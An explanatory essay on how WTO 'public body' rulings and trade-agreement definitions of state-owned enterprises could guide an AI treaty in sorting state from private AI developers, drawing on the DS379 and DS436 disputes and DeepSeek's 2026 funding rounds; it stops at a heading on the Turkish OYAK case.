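# WTO "public body" rulings and trade-treaty definitions of state-owned enterprises as precedents for classifying AI developers

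## Why a treaty might have to sort state developers from private ones

Advanced AI systems can come from a ministry, a military laboratory, a state-owned company, a private company, or some mixture of these. An international agreement on AI might treat these developers differently. It might put duties on private firms and exempt state or military programmes. This would be an owner-based exemption, which frees a developer from duties because of who owns or controls it. The agreement might instead bind only state programmes and leave firms to national law. Under either design, somebody has to decide which developers belong to the state, and the developer, its government and its foreign rivals will all care about the answer.

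Trade lawyers have argued over a similar decision since the 2000s. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose member governments set common rules for trade, they argue about whose money counts as a state subsidy. In regional trade agreements, the question is which companies must follow special rules for state-owned enterprises (SOEs), generally companies that a state owns or controls.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer based in Hangzhou, is hard to classify as state or private. It took outside money for the first time in June 2026, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). In a second round that autumn, it raised 105.5 billion yuan. State investors put up about 27 per cent of that money, against 2 per cent in the first round,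 according to the summary of the deal in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The state investors in the second round included China Mobile and China Telecom, two state telephone companies.

郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) reported that the second-round investors have no votes and hold their stakes through a partnership that owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek. Liang holds 99 per cent of the company that manages the partnership. China Mobile's investment arm supplied 7.65 per cent of the partnership's capital, according to 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), which works out at about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. At least one state investor stayed out of the round because its own rules did not let it join such a structure. The one exception to the no-votes arrangement was in the first round, when the national AI fund, a state fund, invested about 980 million yuan and kept its voting rights.

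An official would see a substantial state presence in DeepSeek by counting the money in its second funding round, but a founder-controlled company by counting votes. Neither count shows what the Chinese government asks DeepSeek to do.

### Ownership, control and function

The phrase "state developer" combines questions of ownership, control and function. Ownership is a matter of who holds the entity's shares and capital. Control is a matter of who decides what it does, whether through votes, board appointments or something less formal. Function is a matter of whether its work counts as the government's job in the country concerned, such as collecting taxes or issuing licences. The three answers coincide for a ministry, which is probably why people rarely separate the questions, but they often differ for a company.

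A hypothetical company, Tarnbrook, trains language models. At its founding, the state pension fund buys 60 per cent of the shares. These shares carry no votes and the founder picks the board, so the state owns most of Tarnbrook but does not control it.

Five years later the pension fund sells its stake, and the state no longer owns any of Tarnbrook. But by then parliament has passed a law that lets the industry minister appoint and dismiss Tarnbrook's chief executive, and the minister uses this power to choose which models the company trains.

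Later, a new government repeals the law, and in ordinary business terms Tarnbrook is now a private company. But the same government also bars hospitals from running any AI system without a safety certificate from Tarnbrook's testing division. The company can now stop a hospital from using an AI system, a power that ordinarily belongs to a regulator, even though the government owns none of its shares and appoints none of its directors.

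A treaty clause about "state-owned" developers would cover Tarnbrook only in its first years, one about "state-controlled" developers only in the middle period, and one about bodies that perform governmental functions only at the end. Even then, the testing division does a regulator's work but the division that trains models does not, so the drafters would have to say whether one division's function determines the status of the whole organization.

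The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich-country governments, concluded that a government can influence a company without owning it, and that ownership does not guarantee influence. The OECD's *Government support and state enterprises in industrial sectors* (2023) gives examples of both high and low state ownership. The Chinese state owns 90 per cent of the steelmaker China Baowu, while France, Germany and Spain together own 26 per cent of Airbus. Whether Airbus counts as a state company depends on the definition used.

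The OECD's guidelines on SOEs tend to define them by control. A company with a minority state shareholding can fall within the guidelines if, for instance, a shareholders' agreement gives the state an effective controlling influence. The guidelines normally exclude stakes below 10 per cent that a government holds through independent asset managers and that confer no control, as well as influence that a government exerts through genuine regulation. The second exclusion matters for AI because a government that licenses models or restricts their export affects what every developer in the country does. If this counted as control, none of those developers would be classed as private.

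### How a countervailing-duty case works

The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (SCM Agreement) defines a subsidy as a financial contribution from the state that confers a benefit, meaning that it leaves the recipient better off. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, a tax break or a supply of goods or services. The rules on duties apply only if the subsidy is specific, meaning that it favours certain enterprises, industries or regions.

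A government that finds an import has benefited from such a subsidy may charge a countervailing duty, an extra import duty that offsets the subsidy, but it must investigate first. Normally the domestic producers of the competing product apply in writing, with evidence of the subsidy, of injury to their industry and of a causal link between the two. The producers who support the application must have more output than those who oppose it and must account for at least a quarter of national production. The investigating authority (the Department of Commerce in the United States, the European Commission in the European Union) then sends out questionnaires and gives exporters and the foreign government at least 30 days to reply. It has a year to finish, or 18 months at most, and must drop the case if the subsidy is less than 1 per cent of the product's value.

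Officials of the importing country are therefore the first to rule on whether a company is part of a foreign state, usually after a complaint from that company's competitors. An AI treaty need not copy this arrangement, but its drafters would have to decide who makes the first ruling.

The exporting government can challenge the duty at the WTO. If talks fail, a panel, usually three trade specialists appointed for that case, examines whether the duty complies with the SCM Agreement. The panel asks whether a reasonable and objective authority could have reached the same conclusion on the same evidence, rather than running the investigation again. The member governments then adopt the panel's report unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it.

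Appeals, which were limited to points of law, went to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven members, three of whom heard each case. It could uphold, modify or reverse a panel's decision, and it could complete the analysis itself if the panel had established enough facts. Later panels have to take adopted reports into account, so the reading of "public body" in a dispute over steel pipe came to matter for banks and mines. The Appellate Body lost its last member in 2020. While it has no members, a government can keep a panel report from taking legal effect by appealing, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void.

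Classifying a company can take years. The dispute that ended in the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2011) began in July and August 2007, when the US Department of Commerce opened investigations into Chinese steel pipe, steel tube, woven sacks and off-road tyres. Commerce announced its findings in June and July 2008, the WTO set up a panel in January 2009, and the Appellate Body reported in March 2011, more than three and a half years after the investigations began. DeepSeek went from having no outside investors to having dozens, several of them state companies, between June and October 2026. If classifying DeepSeek took as long as that dispute, the result would describe an ownership structure it no longer had.

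All the disputes involve the kind of disagreement seen in that case. Commerce had found that state-owned steelmakers supplied steel to the pipe and tube makers on favourable terms, and that state-owned banks made preferential loans. A treasury grant is clearly public money, but it is much less obvious that a steelmaker acts as the state when it sells steel to a customer.

### The three routes in Article 1.1(a)(1)

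Under Article 1.1(a)(1) of the SCM Agreement, a transfer can count as the state's in three ways. First, a government can make it directly, for example through a ministry or tax office. Second, it can come from "any public body", an entity outside the government proper whose conduct the Agreement treats as the government's own. The drafters left the term undefined, and the Appellate Body later read it to require governmental authority. Third, it can come from a private body, which is any entity that is neither a government nor a public body. A private body's transfer counts only if a government or public body "entrusts or directs" it to make the transfer.

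| Route | What an investigating authority must show | What then counts as the state's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The actor is an organ of the state | Every transfer of a kind that the Agreement lists |
| Public body | The entity is governmental in character, though separate from the government | Every transfer of a kind that the Agreement lists |
| Private body under entrustment or direction | The state gave the entity this task, or ordered this act | That act alone |

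Under the WTO's subsidy agreement, financial contributions include grants, loans, injections of share capital, loan guarantees, uncollected taxes, purchases of goods, and the supply of goods or services other than general infrastructure. When a government entrusts or directs a private body to provide one of these, it counts only if the task would normally belong to the government and the practice does not really differ from what governments normally do.

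According to the WTO Appellate Body, a government "entrusts" a private body when it gives that body responsibility for a task, and "directs" it when it uses its authority over the body with some degree of compulsion.

Suppose Tarnbrook sells computing time at a discount to forty manufacturers, and the industry minister ordered one of the discounts, for a maker of drones. If Tarnbrook is a public body, all forty sales are financial contributions by the state, including those its sales staff chose to discount themselves. The authority must still show benefit and specificity before the sales count as subsidies. If Tarnbrook is a private body, only the sale to the drone maker can count as a financial contribution, and only once the authority has evidence of the minister's order.

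A private company's transfers can still fall under the SCM Agreement, but proving it takes more evidence. Once an authority establishes that a company is a public body, each of the company's transfers counts as the government's. The entrustment route requires evidence for each act, and the OECD noted that laws, policy plans or written instructions telling a state enterprise to support another firm are often not public. Importing governments would therefore rather argue about status. Exporting governments have a strong incentive to argue that their companies are private, but an exemption for state developers in an AI treaty would give them a reason to argue the opposite.

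Drafters of an AI agreement could use either of the same two designs. They could attach the duty or exemption to the developer, so that one rule covers every training run and release by a state developer, or they could attach it to the project. If a defence ministry commissioned one model from a company whose other products have no military use, a rule modelled on entrustment or direction would cover that model but not the rest of the company's work. The second design is more precise, but it depends on evidence that a defence ministry is unlikely to hand over.

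### Why trade agreements added chapters on state-owned enterprises

No WTO agreement deals specifically with state enterprises. An older rule on "state trading enterprises" covers only firms with exclusive or special privileges that let them influence imports or exports, and the SCM Agreement concerns subsidies to producers of goods. OECD researchers found that state enterprises both receive a great deal of support and pass it on, as when a state utility sells cheap power to an aluminium smelter. Whether the SCM Agreement covers the support they pass on depends on the disputed meaning of "public body". Governments that wanted firmer rules wrote them into their own trade agreements. The United States put early versions into its deals with Singapore, Australia, Chile, Peru, Colombia and South Korea, which *Taming Leviathan as Merchant* (Matsushita and Lim, 2019) lists among the forerunners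 of the state-enterprise chapter in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2017, but the remaining countries kept the chapter almost intact in its successor, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). The United States, Mexico and Canada wrote their own chapter into their 2020 trade agreement, the USMCA. These chapters restrict subsidies and also require SOEs to buy and sell on commercial terms, without discriminating against the other countries' firms. They define an SOE mainly by shares, votes and board seats, not by governmental authority. Officials can check these figures against a company register if it shows who ultimately owns each shareholder, but in the OECD's experience few governments fully disclose what they own.

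## The 2011 ruling that majority ownership does not make a company a public body

WTO panels take their definition of "public body" from DS379, a dispute over Chinese steel pipe, steel tube, woven sacks and off-road tyres. The dispute followed a change in US policy. From 1984, the US Department of Commerce refused to impose countervailing duties on goods from centrally planned economies, reasoning that a state that owned most businesses would only be subsidising itself. In March 2007 it dropped this policy for China, whose government no longer set most prices. Commerce then had to sort Chinese companies into public and private ones, which had been unnecessary while it regarded the entire economy as the state.

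Commerce opened the four investigations that summer. In each it found that state-owned companies had subsidised the manufacturers by selling them materials, and in three it found that state-owned banks had also subsidised them through loans. The duties, listed in the WTO Appellate Body's report, varied widely among producers.

| Product | Main forms of state support that Commerce found | Countervailing duty |
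|---|---|---|
| Circular welded steel pipe | Hot-rolled steel from state-owned producers; loans from state banks | 29.62–616.83% |
| Light-walled rectangular pipe and tube | Hot-rolled steel from state-owned producers | 2.17–200.58% |
| Laminated woven sacks | Petrochemicals from state-owned producers; loans from state banks; land-use rights | 29.54–352.82% |
| Off-road tyres | Rubber from state-owned producers; loans from state banks | 2.45–14% |

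The suppliers sold their steel, rubber and petrochemicals to the manufacturers or to trading companies. In all four investigations Commerce expressly declined to examine whether the Chinese government had entrusted or directed the suppliers to make these sales. The part of each duty that offset cheap materials therefore depended on the suppliers being public bodies, which would make every sale a financial contribution. If they were private, Commerce had not shown a financial contribution.

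### Majority ownership and the five-factor test

Commerce classed the suppliers as public bodies because the Chinese government held most of their shares. China objected that in earlier investigations Commerce had looked at five factors:

1. government ownership;
2. government presence on the board of directors;
3. government control over the company's activities;
4. the company's pursuit of governmental policies or interests;
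5. whether a statute created the company.

An official can usually answer the questions about shares, directors and founding statutes from documents. The questions about control and policy are harder because they require evidence of how the company is run day to day.

Commerce declined to run the test. In the pipe, tube and sack investigations, it said it had too little evidence. In the tyre investigation, it said the test was unnecessary for a state-owned rubber supplier because it had no information that cast doubt on the link between ownership and control. At the appeal hearing, US lawyers said that Commerce used the test in some cases and not in others. They also acknowledged that Commerce had asked about ownership but not about the other factors, so Commerce was at least partly responsible for the shortage of evidence.

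### The panel's reading

China asked for talks in September 2008, and the panel issued its report in October 2010, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's case history, *Definitive Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties on Certain Products from China*. The panel ruled for the United States on the public body question.

The panel read "public body" as "any entity controlled by a government". It understood control in the everyday financial sense of a controlling interest, and called state ownership "potentially dispositive" evidence of it. It observed that lending money and selling goods are typically done by firms, which fits a definition that includes state-owned firms. It also worried that if only entities with governmental authority counted, a "wide swathe of government-controlled entities" could grant subsidies without making their governments directly responsible.

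China proposed a narrower definition, under which a public body exercises authority that the government has vested in it to perform governmental functions. China accepted that a government may control such a body, and the United States accepted that an entity with governmental authority can be a public body if the government also controls it. They disagreed about entities with only one of these features. A state-controlled steelmaker that only makes and sells steel is a public body under the American definition but a private one under the Chinese definition. In the last phase of the hypothetical AI company Tarnbrook, the government neither owns nor controls it, but hospitals need its safety certificates. Tarnbrook would then fall outside the American definition but could fall within the Chinese one.

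*The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"*, a post on a trade-law blog, describes the positions other governments took. India, Norway and Saudi Arabia opposed the panel's reading. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Turkey supported it. The European Union also supported it, but wanted the Appellate Body to make clearer that ownership or control need not settle every case. Turkey complained that China's definition was ambiguous, because what counts as inherently governmental varies from one political culture to another. That complaint applies at least as strongly to AI, because governments have had little time to settle which work belongs to the state.

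### How the Appellate Body reached governmental authority

China appealed in December 2010, and in March 2011 the WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's definition. It first consulted dictionaries, but their definitions were too broad to settle the question. "Public" can mean belonging to the community, which describes a state-owned steelmaker, or authorised by the community, which describes a regulator. The Spanish and French terms, which have equal standing in WTO law, were just as broad. China pointed out that the Spanish text uses *organismo público* in both the subsidies agreement and the agriculture agreement, where the Appellate Body had already required governmental powers. The Appellate Body did not consider a match in one language decisive.

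The Appellate Body found the structure of Article 1.1(a)(1) more useful. The article refers to "a government or any public body" and adds in parentheses that the Agreement calls both "government". The word therefore has a narrow sense, meaning the state's own organs, such as ministries, and a collective sense that also includes public bodies. The panel had treated the parenthesis as a drafting convenience, but the Appellate Body thought it meant more. It reasoned that if the drafters grouped governments with public bodies, and set both against private bodies, then governments and public bodies must share essential characteristics.

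In an earlier dispute over Canadian dairy products, the Appellate Body had described the essence of government as the effective power to regulate, control or supervise people through lawful authority. It drew on that description in paragraph 290 and concluded that the characteristics governments and public bodies share are governmental functions, or the authority to perform them. This is not conclusive on its own, because someone who sided with the panel could answer that a ministry and a state steelmaker also share a characteristic, since the same people are ultimately in charge of both.

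The entrustment clause gave a further reason to define public bodies by authority rather than ownership. It covers cases where "a government" entrusts a task to a private body or directs it to act, and "government" here includes public bodies. A body cannot give binding orders without authority over the recipient, or hand over a responsibility it never had. In paragraph 294 the Appellate Body therefore inferred that public bodies, like governments, have authority or responsibility. On this reasoning, a steelmaker that only sells steel is not a public body, because it has no one to direct. But the inference assumes that every public body can do whatever the clause allows "a government" to do. If only some can give orders, the steelmaker might still be a public body.

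The Appellate Body then considered what kind of authority counts as governmental. It dismissed the panel's remark about lending and selling, reasoning that firms may make loans more often than governments do, but that this does not show what a public body is. Waiving a tax, another financial contribution listed in the Agreement, is different because taxation is part of a state's sovereign power. The entrustment clause also refers to functions that would "normally" belong to the government. In paragraph 297, the Appellate Body took this to mean that ordinary practice in the country concerned may be relevant, along with how WTO members generally classify such entities.

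Two organisations doing identical work could therefore have different status. If one country's law gives the safety testing of AI models to a state institute and another country leaves it to the market, a testing company might exercise governmental authority in the first country and sell an ordinary service in the second. An AI treaty with this test would treat similar developers differently in some countries, though it would allow for each country's view of its government's role.

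### The panel's worry about evasion

The panel had feared that governments would conceal their role by acting through companies that looked private. The United States likewise argued that a government could present itself as only a shareholder while giving the company orders in private.

The Appellate Body gave two answers to the concern about evasion. First, treaties must be read in good faith, so an interpreter may not choose a meaning on the assumption that a government is trying to escape its obligations. Second, the drafters had already dealt with evasion by including the entrustment route, which can cover the conduct of a company that is not a public body.

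The Appellate Body also saw a danger in a very broad definition, which could let investigating authorities stop looking for entrustment and direction and class any entity with some link to the state as a public body. The Agreement is a compromise between governments that wanted tighter limits on subsidies and governments that wanted tighter limits on the duties used to counter them. The Appellate Body concluded in paragraph 303 that the Agreement's purpose favours neither a broad nor a narrow definition.

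This reply is legally persuasive, since it would be odd to stretch the term "public body" to cover cases meant for the entrustment or direction route. It is a weaker answer to the practical complaint, because if the orders really are given in private, an investigating authority will also struggle to prove entrustment or direction.

The Appellate Body also criticized how the panel had arrived at its definition. The panel tested the Chinese reading at each stage and rejected it each time, then adopted the American reading without examining it nearly as closely. It never asked whether a third reading might be better than both.

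### The articles on state responsibility

China had drawn another argument from general international law. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft and codify international law for the United Nations, finished a set of articles in 2001 on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. Three of them deal with whose acts count as the state's:

- Article 4 covers the state's own organs.
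- Article 5 covers an entity that is not an organ but that national law empowers to exercise elements of governmental authority, so long as it is acting in that capacity at the time.
- Article 8 covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

China argued that the attribution rules in the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility correspond to the three routes in the SCM Agreement, with the Commission's Article 5 as the counterpart of "public body". On that view, a state-owned company without governmental authority would not qualify as a public body.

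The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly had only taken note of them. But treaty interpreters must take account of relevant international law that applies between the parties, which can include customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. The United States doubted that the articles' finer distinctions had become customary law. The panel asked whether the articles could "override" its own reading of the Agreement, decided that they could not, and added that the Agreement's special rule would displace them anyway.

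The Appellate Body used the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility as one aid among several to interpreting the SCM Agreement, since nobody was asking it to apply them in place of the Agreement. It found that Article 5 supported the conclusion it had already reached, and the Commission's commentary did not treat the state's share of an entity's capital as decisive. Because its conclusion did not depend on Article 5, the Appellate Body left open how far that article reflects customary law.

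According to paragraph 309, the Commission's articles attribute only particular conduct to the state, whereas the SCM Agreement also looks at the type of entity. Suppose Tarnbrook, in its last phase, both issues safety certificates and sells cheap computing time. Under Article 5 the certificates are acts of the state, but the sales are not, because the company does not make them in an official capacity. If the whole company is a public body under the SCM Agreement, the sales count too. An AI treaty could apply a test of governmental authority either to particular conduct or to the whole company.

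### The test and the evidence for it

Under the test in paragraph 317, an entity counts as a public body only if it "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". The Appellate Body declined to be more precise because no two governments are alike and the features of public bodies will differ between entities and between states. An investigating authority must examine the entity's core features and its relationship with the government in the narrow sense. Most of the guidance on evidence is in paragraph 318.

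| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| A statute or other legal instrument that expressly gives the entity authority | May make the case straightforward |
| The absence of such a statute | Does not rule out public-body status |
| Actual performance of governmental functions, especially as a sustained and systematic practice | Can be evidence that the entity has governmental authority |
| Meaningful control by the government over the entity and its conduct | Can be evidence of governmental authority in some circumstances |
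| Many formal signs of control, together with evidence that the government really uses it | May permit an inference that the entity exercises governmental authority |
| A majority shareholding and nothing else | Does not show meaningful control, still less governmental authority |

The last row shows two gaps in the American approach. The first is between owning a company and controlling it, as in Tarnbrook's early years, when the state held most of the shares but no votes. The second is between controlling a company and giving it governmental authority. When the minister later chose which models Tarnbrook trained, the government was clearly using its control. Using that control only to raise profits would be poor evidence of governmental authority, since any large shareholder wants profits. Making Tarnbrook ration AI services among public hospitals would be much better evidence.

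The Appellate Body also warned authorities, in paragraph 319, to consider every relevant characteristic and not to focus unduly on any one. It did not assign weights to the characteristics or set a score at which an entity becomes public. This prevents a government from escaping the test by keeping its stake at 49 per cent, but a company may not know whether it is a public body until somebody has investigated it.

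If an owner-based exemption borrowed this test, a government could exploit how easy it is to prove public-body status by statute. To shield a favoured AI developer from treaty duties, it could pass a one-page law giving the developer some official task, then cite that law as evidence. DS379 did not test that kind of behaviour.

### Why the finding on the suppliers failed

The Appellate Body then applied its new definition to Commerce's findings, under the usual test of whether a reasonable and objective authority could have reached them from the evidence.

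The Appellate Body found that Commerce had not justified treating the suppliers as public bodies, because it had relied "principally" on majority ownership. The panel had insisted that Commerce also considered all the other evidence and arguments, but the Appellate Body noted that the panel could not point to any passage where Commerce had done so. The United States argued that China and the Chinese companies had provided hardly any evidence except on ownership. But Commerce had asked only about ownership, and the Appellate Body replied that an investigating authority has a duty to seek out relevant information.

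The strictest sentence in the ruling, in paragraph 346, says that ownership in itself "is not evidence of meaningful control". In paragraph 310, however, the Appellate Body accepted that state ownership can serve as evidence of delegated authority in combination with other elements. The two passages are consistent if ownership counts for something alongside other evidence but for very little on its own.

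The finding on the suppliers therefore broke Article 1.1(a)(1). It also broke two other articles of the Agreement, because a government may not charge a countervailing duty until it has established the elements of a subsidy. The Appellate Body decided only that Commerce had not shown the steel, rubber and petrochemical companies to be public bodies, not that they were private, so Commerce could try again with better evidence.

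### Why the finding on the banks survived

China also challenged Commerce's finding, in the tyre investigation, that state-owned commercial banks were public bodies. Commerce had more evidence for this finding. It relied mostly on an earlier investigation into coated printing paper, in which it had studied the Chinese banking system at length.

The most useful evidence was Article 34 of China's Commercial Banking Law, which requires banks to lend according to the needs of the national economy and under the guidance of state industrial policy. Commerce also had the Bank of China's share-offering document, which stated that the law required commercial banks to consider government macroeconomic policy when they lent. A 2005 OECD report stated that the government appointed the chief executives of the banks' head offices and that the Communist Party kept significant influence over the choice.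 The evidence also included the state's near-complete ownership of the banking sector.

Commerce also found that the banks still lacked adequate skills in analysing and managing risk, which suggests that they were not choosing borrowers as a commercial lender would. In the tyre investigation itself, it cited an International Monetary Fund working paper that found little clear evidence that the banks had become commercially oriented. It also had a statement from a Tianjin city official that the city's state-assets commission supervised the banks.

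The Appellate Body found this sufficient because the evidence indicated that the government meaningfully controlled the banks in the exercise of their functions and that the banks exercised governmental functions on its behalf.

On the banks, the Appellate Body found only that China had failed to prove a breach, and it prefaced this conclusion with the words "Whether or not we would have reached the same conclusion". It also let Commerce borrow from the paper investigation, although an authority normally cannot justify one finding by referring to another (paragraph 354). It made this exception because both investigations concerned the same kind of bank and covered consecutive years, 2005 and 2006, and because China had not objected to the borrowing. A government would have a harder time defending its reliance on a two- or three-year-old study of an AI developer, because the ownership of such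 companies can change quickly.

The Appellate Body was also vague about which governmental functions the banks performed. Its evidence pointed to lending in support of industrial policy, so carrying out such policy under a legal duty seems to have been enough, at least when the state also owned the banks and appointed their heads. State ownership and appointments matter because the legal duty applied to commercial banks generally, so it could not by itself distinguish a state bank from a private one. A law requiring every AI developer in a country to serve the national AI strategy would raise the same difficulty. It would be evidence of the country's approach to AI, but weak evidence of any one developer's status.

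The two outcomes depended heavily on what Commerce had investigated. It established government ownership of both the steelmakers and the banks. For the banks, it also had evidence of a legal duty, the government's power of appointment and signs that the government used its influence. Commerce had not tried to find out whether similar evidence existed for the steelmakers.

### Who has to find the evidence

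The European Union had suggested that the dispute was really about presumptions, with China wanting authorities to presume that a state-owned company was private and the United States wanting them to presume that it was public. The Appellate Body found in paragraph 326 that the Agreement contains no presumption in either direction. An authority that wants to attribute a company's transfer to the state must have positive evidence, either that the company is a public body or that the government entrusted or directed it to act.

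The Appellate Body applied this rule even to the finding it upheld. Commerce had written that the parties to the tyre investigation had not shown any significant change in Chinese banking since the paper investigation. The Appellate Body warned that if this meant China had to prove that its banks were not public bodies, Commerce had misunderstood its task.

Evidence is hard to get because the foreign government and its companies hold most of it. An investigating authority that asks for it and gets no answer may decide on "facts available", meaning the other evidence it has. Commerce did something close to this in the paper investigation, when it classed the banks as public bodies partly because it had not received enough evidence to document how they granted loans. USTR notes that the DS379 panel found that Commerce had used this power improperly in two of the investigations.

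An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with fewer options. An importing country that lacks evidence can still reach a finding and charge a duty at its own border. A treaty body has no border, so the treaty would have to specify what happens when a government refuses to answer questions about a laboratory.

### What changed after the ruling

The WTO's members adopted the ruling on 25 March 2011, and the United States eventually had until 25 April 2012 to comply. Commerce set out its revised reasoning in a memorandum of 18 May 2012, which later became an exhibit before another WTO panel, and issued new findings in July. According to USTR, the United States declared itself in full compliance at the end of August, four years after it imposed the original duties.

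Commentators were unsure how much the definition would change in practice. *What Is a 'Public Body' for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy*, a journal article on the ruling, argued that the new standard created some uncertainty but had not clearly narrowed what conduct the SCM Agreement covers. Authorities might need to ask more questions, but they could still use the entrustment route. The two findings in DS379 support that view, since fuller evidence had been enough to save the finding on the banks. Critics later complained, however, that the test excluded too many state companies.

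The blog post that sorted the governments' submissions ended with a question about the governments that had backed the panel. Presumably some of them did so because their own countervailing-duty laws used government control as the test for a public body. Only the United States had lost the case and had to comply, but a Canadian or Australian authority that kept using that test could now expect to lose similar cases.

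## An Indian iron-ore miner and a Turkish military pension fund

In DS379, Commerce lost on the Chinese steelmakers because it had looked at little except who owned them. It had more evidence in two later disputes outside China. The Indian government owned 98 per cent of a mining company and had a say in most appointments to its board. In Turkey, a military pension fund held most of the votes in a steel group, and a state agency could veto the group's closure or sale. Commerce classified the Indian miner and two Turkish steelmakers as public bodies. WTO adjudicators rejected its reasoning in both disputes because it had shown only that the governments could control the companies, not that they actually did.

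### What Commerce knew about NMDC

India's National Mineral Development Corporation (NMDC) mines iron ore and sells it to steelmakers. The US Department of Commerce charged countervailing duties on hot-rolled steel from India, partly because it thought NMDC had sold the steelmakers high-grade ore too cheaply. India challenged the duties in WTO dispute DS436 and argued that NMDC was not a public body.

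Commerce had given brief reasons. In its review of the duties for 2004, it wrote that the Ministry of Steel governed NMDC and that the government held 98 per cent of the shares. In the 2007 review, it wrote that majority ownership was enough and it need not analyse other factors unless it had information casting doubt on the link between ownership and control. It had said much the same about the Chinese rubber supplier in DS379.

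Commerce had collected more evidence than it discussed. Indian officials had told it that a government selection board chose NMDC's chairman and four other full-time directors, and that the Ministry of Steel appointed two part-time directors from its own staff. In the 2007 review, India reported that the government directly appointed two of the 13 directors and approved the appointment of seven more.

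A WTO panel accepted Commerce's finding. It considered the government's part in choosing directors "extremely relevant" to control, and it gave weight to NMDC's website, which described the company as under the ministry's "administrative control". The panel thought Commerce's finding "effectively amounted" to a finding that the government meaningfully controlled NMDC. India appealed, and the WTO Appellate Body issued its report in December 2014.

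### Two definitions that the Appellate Body refused

Each government asked the Appellate Body to adopt a definition that would settle NMDC's status in its favour. India argued for a narrow one, under which a public body must have the power both to regulate or supervise others and to entrust tasks to private bodies or direct them. A mining company does neither, so NMDC would have been private whatever Commerce found about its board.

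The Appellate Body replied that some public bodies regulate but they need not, and that it had never required a public body to have the power to entrust or direct anyone. This cleared up a doubt about the 2011 ruling, which had used the entrustment clause to help interpret the term "public body". The United States had pointed out that many ministries cannot legally order a private bank to lend, yet nobody considers them private. After DS436, an organization with no power over anyone else can still be a public body if it carries out governmental functions.

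The United States proposed a broader definition of public bodies that would also include any entity a government controls so fully that it "can use the entity's resources as its own", even if the entity has no governmental authority. The proposal makes economic sense, because steelmakers gain as much if a minister makes a mining company sell ore at half price as they would if a ministry sold it at that price.

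US lawyers supported this definition with several arguments from the text:

- They argued that the Agreement uses the word "government" for governments and public bodies together only to save space, just as it uses "certain enterprises" for enterprises, industries and groups of them. The shared label would then not prove that public bodies do governmental work. The Appellate Body accepted that the word may be a shorthand but held that it still helps to show what "public body" means.
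- They also argued that anyone can lend money or sell goods, so these activities cannot distinguish a public body from a private one, whereas government control can. The Appellate Body agreed about the activities. It answered that an authority has to examine the entity's core features and its relationship with the government.
- Finally, they argued that a narrow definition would let subsidies escape the rules, while a broad one would do little harm because an authority must still prove that the recipient benefited. The Appellate Body repeated its view from 2011 that the Agreement's purpose favours neither reading and that the entrustment route remains available.

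The second answer is the least satisfying, since control is itself a relationship with the government. The Appellate Body still gave control some weight, saying in paragraph 4.20 that a government's ability to use a company's resources as its own "may certainly be relevant evidence" of public-body status, but it refused to make that ability the definition.

The difference matters because a government can control a company without giving it governmental authority, as the 2011 ruling had recognised. A government might, for instance, take all of a mining company's profits and spend them on roads. It would be using the company's resources as its own, but the company might still only mine and sell ore.

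### Why the evidence on NMDC was not enough

The Appellate Body reversed the panel because, although the panel had quoted the right test, it had in effect treated the Indian government's ability to control NMDC as decisive. According to the Appellate Body, the panel should have asked whether Commerce had properly established that NMDC possessed or exercised governmental authority, and whether the government "in fact" exercised control over the company and its conduct.

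The Appellate Body called the government's shares, its power over appointments and the phrase on the website "formal indicia of control", which were relevant but insufficient without further evidence and analysis. India had also argued that the appointment of directors was so closely tied to shareholding that it added nothing as evidence. The Appellate Body disagreed. It thought that the power to appoint directors and the independence of those directors are separate matters for an authority to consider.

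Commerce had also ignored evidence that pointed the other way. India had made NMDC a "Miniratna" company, a status that gives selected state companies more freedom over investment and staffing. India told Commerce that NMDC ran on commercial principles and made its own decisions, except on certain personnel matters and on investments above set limits. The Appellate Body did not find that this was true, but it found that Commerce should have considered what the status meant for the government's control and called the panel's failure to check this "troubling".

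What Commerce had written in its decision also mattered. US lawyers cited the website phrase during the WTO case, but Commerce had not relied on it. The lawyers also told the Appellate Body that NMDC performed a government function in India's legal order, but Commerce had made no such finding. An authority has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, so evidence it collected but never discussed is of little help later.

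Commerce could have supported its finding with records of the ministry telling NMDC how much ore to produce, what to charge or which steelmakers to supply. Failing that, it could have shown how the government-approved directors voted when the ministry and the company disagreed. The Appellate Body also said that government policy for a company's sector can be evidence of whether the company is a public body, so a national plan to give Indian steelmakers cheap ore would have helped, especially if NMDC's sales followed it. Indian law or practice that treated the mining of state-owned minerals as the government's own task would also have helped. Commerce would have had to weigh any of this evidence against NMDC's Miniratna status in its written decision.

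### The second finding on NMDC

The United States reopened the case to comply with the ruling, and Commerce again treated NMDC's ore sales as financial contributions. India brought a compliance proceeding, a second WTO case on whether the losing side has corrected its measure. The original panel heard it and reported in November 2019.

This time, Commerce's finding that NMDC was a public body survived. *US failed to comply in dispute over Indian steel products* (Raja, 2019) reports that the panel concluded India had not shown any breach of Article 1.1(a)(1). India also complained that Commerce had not properly notified it of the information required on the legal implications of NMDC's Miniratna status, but the panel held that this claim fell outside the proceeding. The panel ruled against the United States on other points, including one subsidy programme that Commerce had wrongly found to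 be specific and a US statute on how to assess injury to domestic producers.

NMDC's status under the duties thus depended heavily on how well Commerce investigated and explained it. India had the burden of proving Commerce wrong, so the panel's conclusion is narrower than a declaration that NMDC is a public body.

The report never took legal effect. The United States appealed on 18 December 2019, when the Appellate Body had only one member left. It wanted to get rid of the findings against it, but the appeal also left its win on NMDC without legal force. In 2023 India and the United States agreed to end the dispute along with five others.

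### OYAK and the Erdemir steelmakers

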